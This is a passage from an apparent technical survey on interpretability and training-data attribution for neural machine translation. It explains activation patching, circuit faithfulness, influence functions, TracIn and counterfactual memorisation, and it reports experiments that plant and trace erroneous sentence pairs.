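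The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Its task was to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to the other person. The right ending is *Mary*, and the model partly relies on the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find a direction in a feed-forward network that seemed to store this order. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

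| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Running vector after the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Values above 100% mean that the model now tended to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. In the feed-forward network, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation shifted the output slightly toward the right name. In the running vector that all layers add to, the effect persisted in both checks, so patching a direction can find one that the model actually uses.

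Steering carries a similar risk, because it adds vectors to runs in which they would not normally occur. The removal experiments partly address this risk. Removing the language heads, the translation heads or the task-initiation features damaged ordinary translations, which should not happen if the model doesn't use those components.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often look beyond single components for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether there is only one such circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

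They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The number of explanations grew in larger networks, and no network had just one interpretable circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one.

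These networks are very different from a translation model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in larger models, but they argue that someone would have to demonstrate this. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and others argued that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the model. By that standard, the explanation based on translation heads succeeds. But meeting that standard doesn't show that these heads are *the* mechanism of translation, since a different set of components might pass the same tests.

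### When the score prefers the worse circuit

To choose between circuits, researchers usually keep each circuit in turn, replace the signals from the rest of the network, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. Circuit researchers call this match faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than in the debate about explanations. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They judged quality by how often a circuit gave the expected answer on new inputs, which for most tasks was the full model's own answer.

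They compared circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, for tasks such as completing names and comparing years. The worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, but it was on average only 1 to 2 percentage points worse in these cases. These mistakes became more frequent and sometimes larger when the researchers used zeros as replacements instead of activations from other prompts.

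Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. The parts that remain in the circuit receive altered inputs from the parts outside it, so a circuit can score well because it still works with those altered inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. In 96 pairs, a restoration made the better circuit score higher, and the correction also held on new inputs. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that context can cause the error but doesn't measure how easy it is to avoid in practice.

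Their measure of quality has a related weakness. They also calculated it with replaced signals, so it compares how well two circuits work in isolation, but the question is what each contributes inside the full model. None of the tasks was translation, but the problem would apply to any circuit for *contract* that researchers chose by such a score.

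## Estimating the influence of training sentences from gradients

Changing a component can show what a translation model uses, but not where the model learned it. If a model translates *Ich habe den Vertrag gestern unterschrieben* as *I signed the treaty yesterday*, its developers may want to find the training pairs that taught it to write *treaty*. Retraining without each pair in turn would take far too long, so researchers use gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not the embeddings, to estimate the result. The loss is the negative log-probability of a translation, so a lower loss means a more probable translation.

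### Giving one sentence pair more weight

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to neural networks. They ask what would happen if one training pair counted slightly more. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training pairs and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Adding the loss of pair $z$ with a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so:

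$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

The gradient of $R$ was also zero at the old minimum. For a small $\epsilon$, its value at the new one is therefore about $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the change in the weights gives:

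$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

By the chain rule, the loss on a test sentence then changes at the rate:

$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Every pair starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the result by $-1/n$ therefore estimates the effect of removal.

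Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. In Koh and Liang's version, a negative value means giving the pair more weight lowers the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means removing the pair should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The examples below also use positive scores for pairs that lower the loss, which are the pairs that support the error if the test translation is wrong.

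The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached this point. The loss of a neural translation model has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the actual effects of removing examples and retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also got useful estimates for a small neural network by using a convex approximation of the loss around its final weights.

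The Hessian's size is another obstacle. A Marian-MT translation model has about 74 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 5.5 quadrillion entries, too many to store or invert in practice. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without writing out the matrix.

### What curvature changes

A simpler method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. Consider an invented model with only two weights, whose gradient for the test translation, or probe, is (2, −1). The Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table scores three training pairs:

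| Training pair | Gradient | Dot product with the probe | Influence with the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2/4 + 1/1 = 1.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2/4 − 2/1 = −1.5 |
| C | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4/4 − 1/1 = 0 |

Pairs A and C have the same dot product, but only A has influence once curvature is included. The gradients of C and the probe align strongly on the first weight but have opposite signs on the second. The curvature of 4 means that the loss on the training data as a whole rises steeply when the first weight moves. Counting C more heavily in training therefore moves this weight only a quarter as far as the gradient alone suggests, and the resulting benefit exactly cancels the harm from the second weight. The gradients of A and the probe have the same sign on both weights, so A keeps a positive score.

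With 1.9 million training pairs, removing A would raise the probe's loss by only 1.5/1,900,000, less than one millionth.

### TracIn

A dot product of gradients at the final weights can miss the influence of a training pair that was important early in training, because the pair's gradient is close to zero once the model translates it almost perfectly. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the training process instead. A training step of size $\eta$ on pair $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, so it lowers the loss on the test sentence by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z)$. The pair's score is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used $z$.

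Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up dot products at $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the weights $\theta_i$ saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. In the idealised version, which measures the actual change in loss at each step, the scores of all examples add up to the total reduction in test loss during training. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan also helped develop, has a similar property called completeness.

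On a digit classifier, the predicted change in loss at each step had a 0.978 correlation with the actual change. Choosing checkpoints introduces more error, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full scores than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small late in training.

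The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Translation models usually learn from large batches with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Garima and colleagues divide the effect of a batch among its examples and expect the checkpoint formula to remain useful with other optimisers.

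TracIn and influence functions also treat repeated sentences differently. Suppose the corpus contains fifty near copies of a pair that translates *Vertrag* as *treaty*. Removing one copy would hardly change the model, so an influence function that estimated this effect accurately would give it a score close to zero. TracIn gives credit to each copy that moved the weights toward that translation. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the copies matter together. TracIn's scores are more useful to a developer who plans to delete all fifty.

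### Finding the pairs behind a translation error

When a customer reports a translation error, a company's engineers can search the training data for related mistakes, remove them and retrain the model. The engineers often write the search patterns by hand. In *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022) tested whether TracIn could replace this work.

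Researchers trained German-to-English Transformers on parliamentary debates and news commentary, and computed TracIn scores at five checkpoints. They compared gradients using cosine similarity instead of the dot product because longer translations tend to have larger gradients, and cosine similarity ignores gradient magnitude.

To know which pairs to look for, they planted four errors in the training data. *August* became *January*, *Deutschland* ("Germany") became *Italy*, *Oktober* became *December* and *Türkei* ("Turkey") became *New Zealand*, each in about 60% of the relevant pairs. They then used test sentences containing these German words as probes and searched subsets of about 8,000 to 15,000 training pairs. The planted errors made up a large part of these subsets, so picking pairs at random would give a precision of roughly 20% to 30%.

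The estimated influence depends heavily on which weights the gradient covers. One probe paired *Noch kommt Volkswagen glimpflich durch* with *Volkswagen gets off lightly*. When the researchers replaced the German sentence with an unrelated one, the similarity was still 0.44 for output-layer gradients, but only 0.006 for source-embedding gradients. The similarity of output-layer gradients therefore mostly reflects shared English words.

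Ranking training pairs by output-layer gradients can lead a developer to delete good data. For a probe with *25. August* translated as *25 January*, the three pairs ranked highest by these gradients all contained the correct translation of *Januar* as *January*. With source-embedding gradients, two of the top three pairs contained the planted error.

Lam and colleagues suspected that the error was hard to isolate because a sentence's gradient combines information from all its tokens. They proposed two extensions, both of which compare the wrong translation with a better one:

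- Gradient masking computes the loss only on the tokens that differ. In the most exact version, these are only the tokens that contain the error.
- Gradient difference subtracts the gradient of the better translation from that of the wrong one, so that much of what they have in common cancels out.

The better translation can be a human reference or the model's own output with the error corrected. The table shows the percentage of planted errors among the top 1% of retrieved pairs, averaged over the four error types:

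| Probe | Source embeddings | Output layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 84.6 | 72.0 | 50.3 |
| Wrong translation, only the error counted | 95.7 | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| Wrong translation minus human reference | 93.0 | 85.6 | 58.4 |
| Wrong translation minus corrected output | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.7 |

Subtracting the gradient of the corrected output works much better than subtracting that of a human reference, probably because a reference also differs in ways unrelated to the error. Precision stayed high even in the top 10%, at 98.6% for the source embeddings. In a second model, whose embeddings and output layer shared weights, gradient difference reached a precision in the top 1% of 89.1% for the embeddings and 69.1% for the whole model.

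### Copied sentences

Lam and colleagues also tested an error that does not involve particular words. They added 176,004 training pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. The model trained with these pairs sometimes copied its input, and BLEU fell from 29.99 to 17.64. They chose 40 of the copied outputs as probes and searched a subset of 476,004 training pairs, 37% of which were copies.

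Plain TracIn did best here. With gradients of the whole model, 99.4% of its top 10% were copies, compared with 94.9% for gradient difference. With source-embedding gradients, the figures were 93.0% and 70.8%. A human reference differs from a copied sentence almost everywhere, so comparing the two doesn't help isolate the error. Lam and colleagues left out gradient masking because it would have masked every token of the translation, reducing the loss to zero.

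The retrieved copies often shared no content words with the probe. For a copied headline about a golfer, one of the top results was a copied heading for a list of exhibitors. Gradients can therefore reflect the type of error as well as its vocabulary. This finding is more interesting than the retrieval itself, since a simple program could also find exact copies by comparing the two sides of each pair.

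### Why the filter could not run by itself

Despite this accuracy, Lam and colleagues concluded that a general automatic filter was not yet possible. The best settings for one type of error worked poorly for the other, so an engineer would have to know the type of error before choosing a method. Source embeddings and gradient difference worked best for swapped words, while copied sentences required the whole model and no subtraction.

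It was also unclear how many pairs to remove. The highest score varied so much between probes, even for the same error, that no fixed threshold worked. Cutting each ranking at its largest gap between neighbouring scores would have removed fewer than five pairs on average, although there were between 925 and 7,417 planted errors. Removing a fixed percentage would work only if the developer knew how common the error was.

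The experiment shows that TracIn can find planted errors. It doesn't show how much removing the top-ranked pairs would improve the translation, because the researchers did not retrain the model without them. Real errors may also come from many different pairs, whereas here the researchers knew the cause in advance.

### Approximating the Hessian

TracIn leaves out curvature. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, kept part of it by using Arnoldi iteration, which finds the directions in which the Hessian is largest:

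1. Start with a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian repeatedly. Each product can be computed without writing out the matrix.
2. Remove from each new vector whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. After $n$ rounds, these vectors define a small space in which to approximate the Hessian.
3. Within this space, find the $m$ directions $\mathbf{e}_k$ with the largest curvatures $\lambda_k$ in absolute value.
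4. For any two sentence pairs, project the gradients onto these directions and divide by the curvature:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})\approx\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\bigl(\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\nabla L(z)\bigr)\bigl(\mathbf{e}_k\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\bigr)}{\lambda_k}$$

The first three steps need to run only once. For a Transformer translation model, 200 rounds took 139 minutes.

Keeping only the directions with the largest curvature speeds up the calculation, but it can also change the ranking of training examples. In the two-weight example, keeping just the direction with curvature 4 gives A a score of 0.5 and C a score of 1, which reverses their order. Dropping one of two directions is an extreme case, but the exact formula does give more importance to directions with low curvature, which the approximation discards. Schioppa and colleagues argue that errors in these directions matter less for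 the underlying minimisation problem, and that dividing by a small curvature amplifies noise in the estimated Hessian.

Their translation experiments used self-influence, a training pair's influence on its own loss. Unusual pairs tend to have high self-influence, so ranking pairs by it can help find bad data. The researchers trained a German-to-English model on clean data, sampled 4,096 training pairs and shuffled the translations of 256 of them. Ranking by Arnoldi scores detected the shuffled pairs with an AUC of 93.8 and an average precision of 54.4, compared with an average precision of about 6 for random ranking. The best result for random projection, which ignores curvature, was 85.6 and 31.3. Using only the last three decoder layers lowered the Arnoldi results to 83.7 and 28.5.

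They also filtered 100 million German-English pairs collected from the web. They scored every pair with a model trained on cleaner data, kept those with the lowest self-influence and trained new models. Training on everything gave 17.8 BLEU, and simple filtering rules gave 22.6. The table shows BLEU after filtering by self-influence:

| Scoring method | 1% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
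| Random projection | 8.7 | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| Arnoldi iteration | 19.6 | 30.3 | 30.8 |

Most of the gain does not require curvature, which adds about two more points at 5% and 10%. Schioppa and colleagues think the cleanest 1% was too simple to teach useful translation patterns. On data that the winning system of a 2018 filtering competition had already cleaned, Arnoldi scores raised BLEU from 36.32 to as much as 37.38.

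The researchers trained on the selected data, so their results are good evidence that the scores can improve a training corpus. Self-influence identifies pairs that don't fit the rest of the data. No experiment in the paper traces an individual translation back to its training pairs, so the results don't show which pairs led a model to write *treaty*.

### Different models from the same data

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Two runs on the same corpus can therefore produce different models, and a training pair may have a high influence score in one and a low score in the other. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how a pair changes the distribution of results across training runs.

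Distributional attribution methods compare the distribution of an output across training runs with and without a training example. They can measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to match the other. For example, suppose *contract* has a probability of 0.80 in every run with a certain training pair, but without it the probability is 0.70 in half the runs and 0.90 in the other half. The mean is 0.80 in both cases, so an influence score based on the mean would be zero, even though the pair made the probability consistent across runs.

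Using the same random seed for both runs does not solve the problem, because removing one example can shift all later ones to different batches, and small differences early in training can lead to very different final weights.

The distributional view also helps explain why influence estimates often fail to predict the effect of removing one example. That effect is tiny compared with the random variation between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation near zero for individual runs but a clear one after averaging over many. In an image task, they removed the 5,000 training examples that looked most harmful. Choosing them by average scores from ten models improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each model.

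They also prove that influence functions can arise without the convexity assumption. The effect of a small change in an example's weight, tracked through every training step, approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof still assumes plain gradient descent that converges to a local minimum with suitably shrinking steps. Their main experiments don't include language, and training a large translation model many times would take a lot of computation.

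### When only the final model is available

Public translation models often come without checkpoints or the means to repeat their training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that how much a sentence pair contributed during training cannot be reconstructed from the final model alone, so the question becomes how sensitive the model is to that pair now, which can be measured.

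Their standard for comparison is further training. Starting from the final weights, one continues training with the full data and, separately, without pair $z$. If $g$ is the loss on the test sentence, the sensitivity is:

$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(\text{further training without }z)-g(\text{further training with all data})\bigr]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over random orders of the data. Subtracting the second term removes the change that further training would cause even if no pair were missing. Wei and colleagues show mathematically that gradient dot products and influence functions both approximate this quantity.

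The approximations varied in accuracy. Dot products agreed well with the results of short further training in some experiments, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched the dot products' best agreement. All the methods did much worse on an image classifier and a BERT sentiment classifier than on models for small tables of data. Averaging over more random orders improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

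The method is useful, but it doesn't answer the developer's question of where the model learned *treaty*. A model may have learned the word from a pair that it now translates perfectly, and removing that pair from further training might change nothing. The method also requires the original training data, which developers of public models don't always release.

### One sum for data, components and training steps

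Training-data attribution and component attribution usually give separate answers. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, combine them by writing a model's output as its output before training plus the changes made by every training step. They then divide each change among the weights and training examples. For example $k$, weight $i$ and step $s$, the contribution is:

$$\psi_{s,i,k}=\begin{pmatrix}\text{average slope of the output}\\\text{with respect to weight }i\text{ during step }s\end{pmatrix}\times\begin{pmatrix}\text{part of that weight's step}\\\text{due to example }k\end{pmatrix}$$

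The final output equals the original output minus all these contributions and a term for the regular shrinking of weights during training. Unlike the basic TracIn formula, this formula accounts for the rescaling in AdamW, a common variant of Adam. An attention layer's score is the sum of the contributions of all its weights, and a training example's score is the sum of all that example's contributions. In principle, one could investigate which attention heads learned to write *treaty* from which sentence pairs.

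Storing every contribution would take far too much memory, so Eichin and colleagues used 37 saved checkpoints of EuroLLM, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and simulated one training step at each. The summed contributions matched the average change in loss to within about 0.01%. Most of the improvement came from the feed-forward layers until around step 60,000, after which attention layers contributed more. The study did not test translation or trace EuroLLM's outputs to individual training sentences.

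Even when the scores add up to an accurate total, the score of a single example may not predict the effect of removing it. On two image tasks, ExPLAIND's data scores predicted these effects about as well as TracIn's scores did, but none of the tested methods predicted them well. Eichin and colleagues say ExPLAIND is not designed to give causal explanations.

Recent work on training-data attribution mostly targets general language models, and little of it seems to concern translation. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a trained model in two directions for a generated text, then ranks training examples by how much their loss changes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the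 training examples.

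## Retraining without a sentence to see what it taught

To find out whether a training pair taught a model to translate *Vertrag* as *treaty*, researchers can train one model on the whole corpus and another without that pair, then compare the probability each assigns to *treaty*. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Influence functions use gradients to estimate its result, but they rely on assumptions about the shape of the loss and the optimiser that retraining does not need.

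Results vary randomly between training runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe, so researchers have to average over many runs, which quickly requires a lot of computation. A check in *LoRIF* (2026) required 2,550 models to measure the effects of just 50 training examples on GPT-2 Small. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models, each with a different example missing. Models with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, so removing an example shrank one batch from eight examples to seven and left the others unchanged.

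### Memorised, or learnt from other sentences

A model that translates a training sentence well may have memorised the translation, or it may have learnt the words and phrases from other pairs. Counterfactual memorisation distinguishes the two. It is the expected score on a pair when the pair was in the training data, minus the expected score when it was not:

$$\text{CM}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni z}\bigl[L(A(S),z)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni z}\bigl[L(A(S),z)\bigr]$$

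Here $S$ is a random part of the corpus, $A(S)$ is a model trained on it, and $L$ is the model's score on pair $z$, such as the probability it assigns to the human translation. As an invented example, suppose a pair scores 0.90 when it is in the training data and 0.15 when it is not. The difference is 0.75, so the models needed to be trained on this pair to reproduce its translation. If another pair scores 0.90 and 0.85, the difference is 0.05, and the models learnt nearly everything they needed from other data.

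Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found an affordable way to estimate this for image classifiers. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. They instead trained each model on a random part of the data. For any example, some models have seen it and others have not, so one collection of models provides scores for all examples at once. Four models are enough to show the idea with the two invented pairs:

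| Model | Trained on | Score on pair A | Score on pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 2 | A only | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | B only | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 4 | neither | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Pair A averages 0.90 in models 1 and 2 and 0.15 in models 3 and 4. Pair B averages 0.90 in models 1 and 3 and 0.85 in models 2 and 4. The number of models needed depends on the desired precision, not on the number of examples. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out a drawback of sharing models: one unusual training run affects the measurements for all test examples, so their errors are correlated.

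Training on random parts of the corpus also changes the estimates for near-duplicates. Suppose pair A had one near copy and either was enough to learn the translation. Removing just one of them from the full corpus would then have no effect. If each model were trained on a random half instead, about half of the models without A would also lack the copy, so the average score without A would be about 0.53 and the estimated memorisation about 0.38. If there were fifty near copies, almost every half would contain some of them, and the estimate for each pair would be close to zero.

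### A map of five million translation pairs

In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) measured counterfactual memorisation for translations of a million English sentences into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. For each language they trained 40 Transformers, each on a random half of the million pairs. They scored a translation by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences would not score lower just because of their length. Memorisation estimates from the first 20 models correlated at 0.94 with those from the last 20.

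Of the reported features, the rarity of the rarest word in a translation correlated most strongly with counterfactual memorisation (a rank correlation of 0.46). Memorisation also tended to be higher for sentences whose words the model splits into many tokens (0.40 for the source) and for long sentences (0.26). A small neural network given 28 such features predicted memorisation with a correlation of about 0.7, even for languages it had not been trained on.

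How the translation relates to the source matters too, as these English-Dutch pairs illustrate:

| English sentence | Dutch translation | Score with training | Score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values.* | word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| *Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change.* | leaves out the adventure | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
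| *There are periods and stages in the collective life of humanity.* | adds "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| *I don't know how she did it, but she did it.* | loose paraphrase | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The last two differences are small because the models never learnt these translations well, even after 100 passes through the training data. A small difference can therefore mean either that a model learnt a translation from other pairs or that it hardly learnt it at all, and both scores are needed to tell which. Dankers and colleagues found that models rarely memorise the noisiest pairs, such as *She's not a child anymore* paired with a German sentence that means "You spoiled the child, Matthew". This may help explain why translation models can learn from noisy web data.

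The exact memorisation values depend on how one measures success. When Dankers and colleagues scored the models' own translations with BLEU instead of using probabilities, the new values had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the original ones, although the main relationships with length and word frequency remained.

### Removing one region of the map at a time

To find out which pairs help a model translate new sentences, Dankers and colleagues removed groups of English-Dutch pairs with similar scores, up to 750,000 source tokens at a time, and trained three new models without each group. Removing pairs with high counterfactual memorisation generally hurt the models most, lowering BLEU and the probability of correct translations and making hallucinations more likely when the source had an extra token inserted. Removing pairs whose scores were nearly equal with and without training on them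 had the least effect.

A plausible reason is that other pairs cannot easily replace highly memorised ones, which contain more three-word sequences that occur nowhere else in the group. The damage after retraining is evidence of what the groups contribute, which a correlation with memorisation alone would not provide. However, the effect was measured for whole groups, so a particular sentence within one may have contributed nothing.

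### Memorised sentences break more easily

Useful pairs can also be fragile. In the study cited earlier that traced hallucinations to noise, Raunak and colleagues trained ten German-to-English Transformers, each on about 101,000 of 160,000 pairs from TED talks, to estimate how strongly the models memorised each pair. One of the most memorised pairs, with a memorisation value of 0.94, translated *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* as *gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble*.

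They then took the 100 most memorised source sentences and 100 random others, added one of 30 common words to the beginning of each, and compared the new translations with the old ones. The translation changed almost entirely for 51 of the memorised sentences but only one of the others. Memorisation here was measured by character overlap. The counts were 42 and 2 when it was measured with BLEU, and only 8 and 4 when a translation had to match the human one exactly.

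The memorisation estimates are rough because there were only ten models, and a typical pair was left out of the training data for only three or four of them. The contrast remained when Raunak and colleagues kept only pairs that had been left out at least four times. A more serious concern is that memorised sentences are often odd, and odd sentences might be fragile even for a model that never trained on them. Dankers and colleagues found evidence against this. Sentences that triggered hallucinations had higher memorisation values when the model had trained on them, but not when it had trained on a different selection of data.

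### Planting wrong pairs in the corpus

Raunak and colleagues also examined hallucinations that occur without any change to the source. They suspected that mismatched training pairs cause them, so they trained a new model for each pattern of mismatch, adding 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 good ones. They tested each model on 21 German sentences and identified the hallucinations by hand. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

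| Added pairs | Hallucinations | Repetitive hallucinations | Copies of a training translation | BLEU on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| Different sources with different translations | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| Different sources with 21 repeated translations | 9 | 1 | 8 | 33.26 |
| 21 repeated sources with different translations | – | 16 | 0 | 34.03 |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | – | – | – | 33.89 |

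When many sources shared a wrong translation, the model often produced one of these translations for sentences it had never seen. For example, it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as *the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this*. When given a source that had appeared with a thousand different wrong translations, the model tended to repeat itself. With the 21 repeated pairs, it memorised the wrong translations.

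BLEU scores hardly reveal any of this, because they stayed within half a point of the clean model's. The experiment is good evidence that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, since the added pairs were the only planned difference between the models. It gives weaker support for diagnosing an existing model from its outputs. In the English-to-German direction, only 2 of the 21 outputs were copies of a training translation, and 10 were repetitive. A developer who finds a copied sentence has good reason to search the corpus for repeated translations, but the type of hallucination alone does not establish the cause.

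### What a student model inherits

Developers often use sequence-level distillation to make a smaller, faster translation model. A larger teacher model translates all the source sentences in the corpus, and the smaller student model learns from these translations instead of the human ones. Raunak and colleagues warned that distillation could multiply errors. Their automatic detector flagged 41 likely hallucinations in the human translations of the TED corpus, 120 in the clean model's translations, and 688 in the output of the model trained with 21 repeated translations.

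Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied whether memorization passes from a teacher model to a student trained on the teacher's translations. They used five language pairs and corpora of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. They also trained a baseline model of the student's size directly on the human translations, so any difference between student and baseline comes from the teacher's text.

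The students translated better than the baselines, but they also reproduced human translations from the original corpus 3.4% more often, even though they had seen only about 18% of these translations, the ones the teacher had reproduced word for word. Students could complete a 57% larger share of their reproduced translations than baselines could after reading at most three-quarters of the source. Repetitive hallucinations were also 31% more common in students on average, though not for Polish to English.

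These are relative increases in rare events. For English to German, repetitive hallucinations rose from 0.014% to 0.021% of translations. Students also picked up new errors from the teacher's text. Given only *Electrical industry in Dominican*, one student, but not the teacher, added the website name *AmarillasLatinas.net*, which appeared later in the full training sentence.

However, students reproduced few of the translations that the teacher could produce only after training on them, and they translated the source sentences of badly matched pairs better than both the teacher and the baseline did. Dankers and Raunak also reduced the student's repetitive hallucinations by 59%, with little change in BLEU, by briefly training the teacher on 500,000 pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. Training the teacher on random pairs did not reduce these hallucinations.

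Distillation may not increase memorisation in general language models as it did in the translation study. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that students memorised less than half as much as baselines of the same size. Of 1,955 passages that only the teacher had memorised, a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities inherited 18, and one trained on the teacher's text inherited 50. Even the student trained on text memorised less overall than the baseline, so the training method alone cannot explain why the results differ from those for translation. The two studies also define memorisation differently, and the language models had been trained on other text before distillation.

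### Removing all bilingual documents

Retraining gives clearer results when the removed group is large. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English and either German, French or Spanish. They removed every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total, then restored one kind of document at a time. The table gives BLEU averaged over six translation directions:

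| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only translated documents restored | 20.2 |
| Only documents that switch between languages restored | 12.4 |

Adding back only the translated documents, about 14% of the bilingual ones, restored most of the lost quality. Without bilingual documents, a model could still convey the gist of a sentence but lost details, such as when it translated *his kids* into German as *seine Familie* ("his family"). Removing any one web page would almost certainly have had no visible effect, because thousands of others contain the same word correspondences.

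### A training procedure is not one model

Retraining measures how data affects the models a training procedure produces. Suppose a company's model wrongly writes *treaty* for *Vertrag*, and the developers retrain it ten times with a certain sentence pair in the corpus and ten times without it. Eight of the models trained with the pair write *treaty*, compared with three of those trained without it. The pair makes the error more likely, but three models learnt the error without it, and the company's original model might have done so too. The comparison also doesn't show how a model used the pair. The model may have stored the sentence or adjusted a general preference for *treaty*, and finding out would require examining its components.

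The effect also depends on the rest of the training. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a language model that received all its translated text at the start of training learnt to translate, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out. Testing only the final model could make those sentences appear worthless.

Retraining without any of the near copies of a pair measures their joint effect, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that such group measurements are more stable than those for single examples. But the result is one number for the whole group, and dividing it among the copies requires a further rule for sharing credit. The developers also have to find the copies first, and gradient estimates could help with that.

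### Deleting influential examples, or rewriting them

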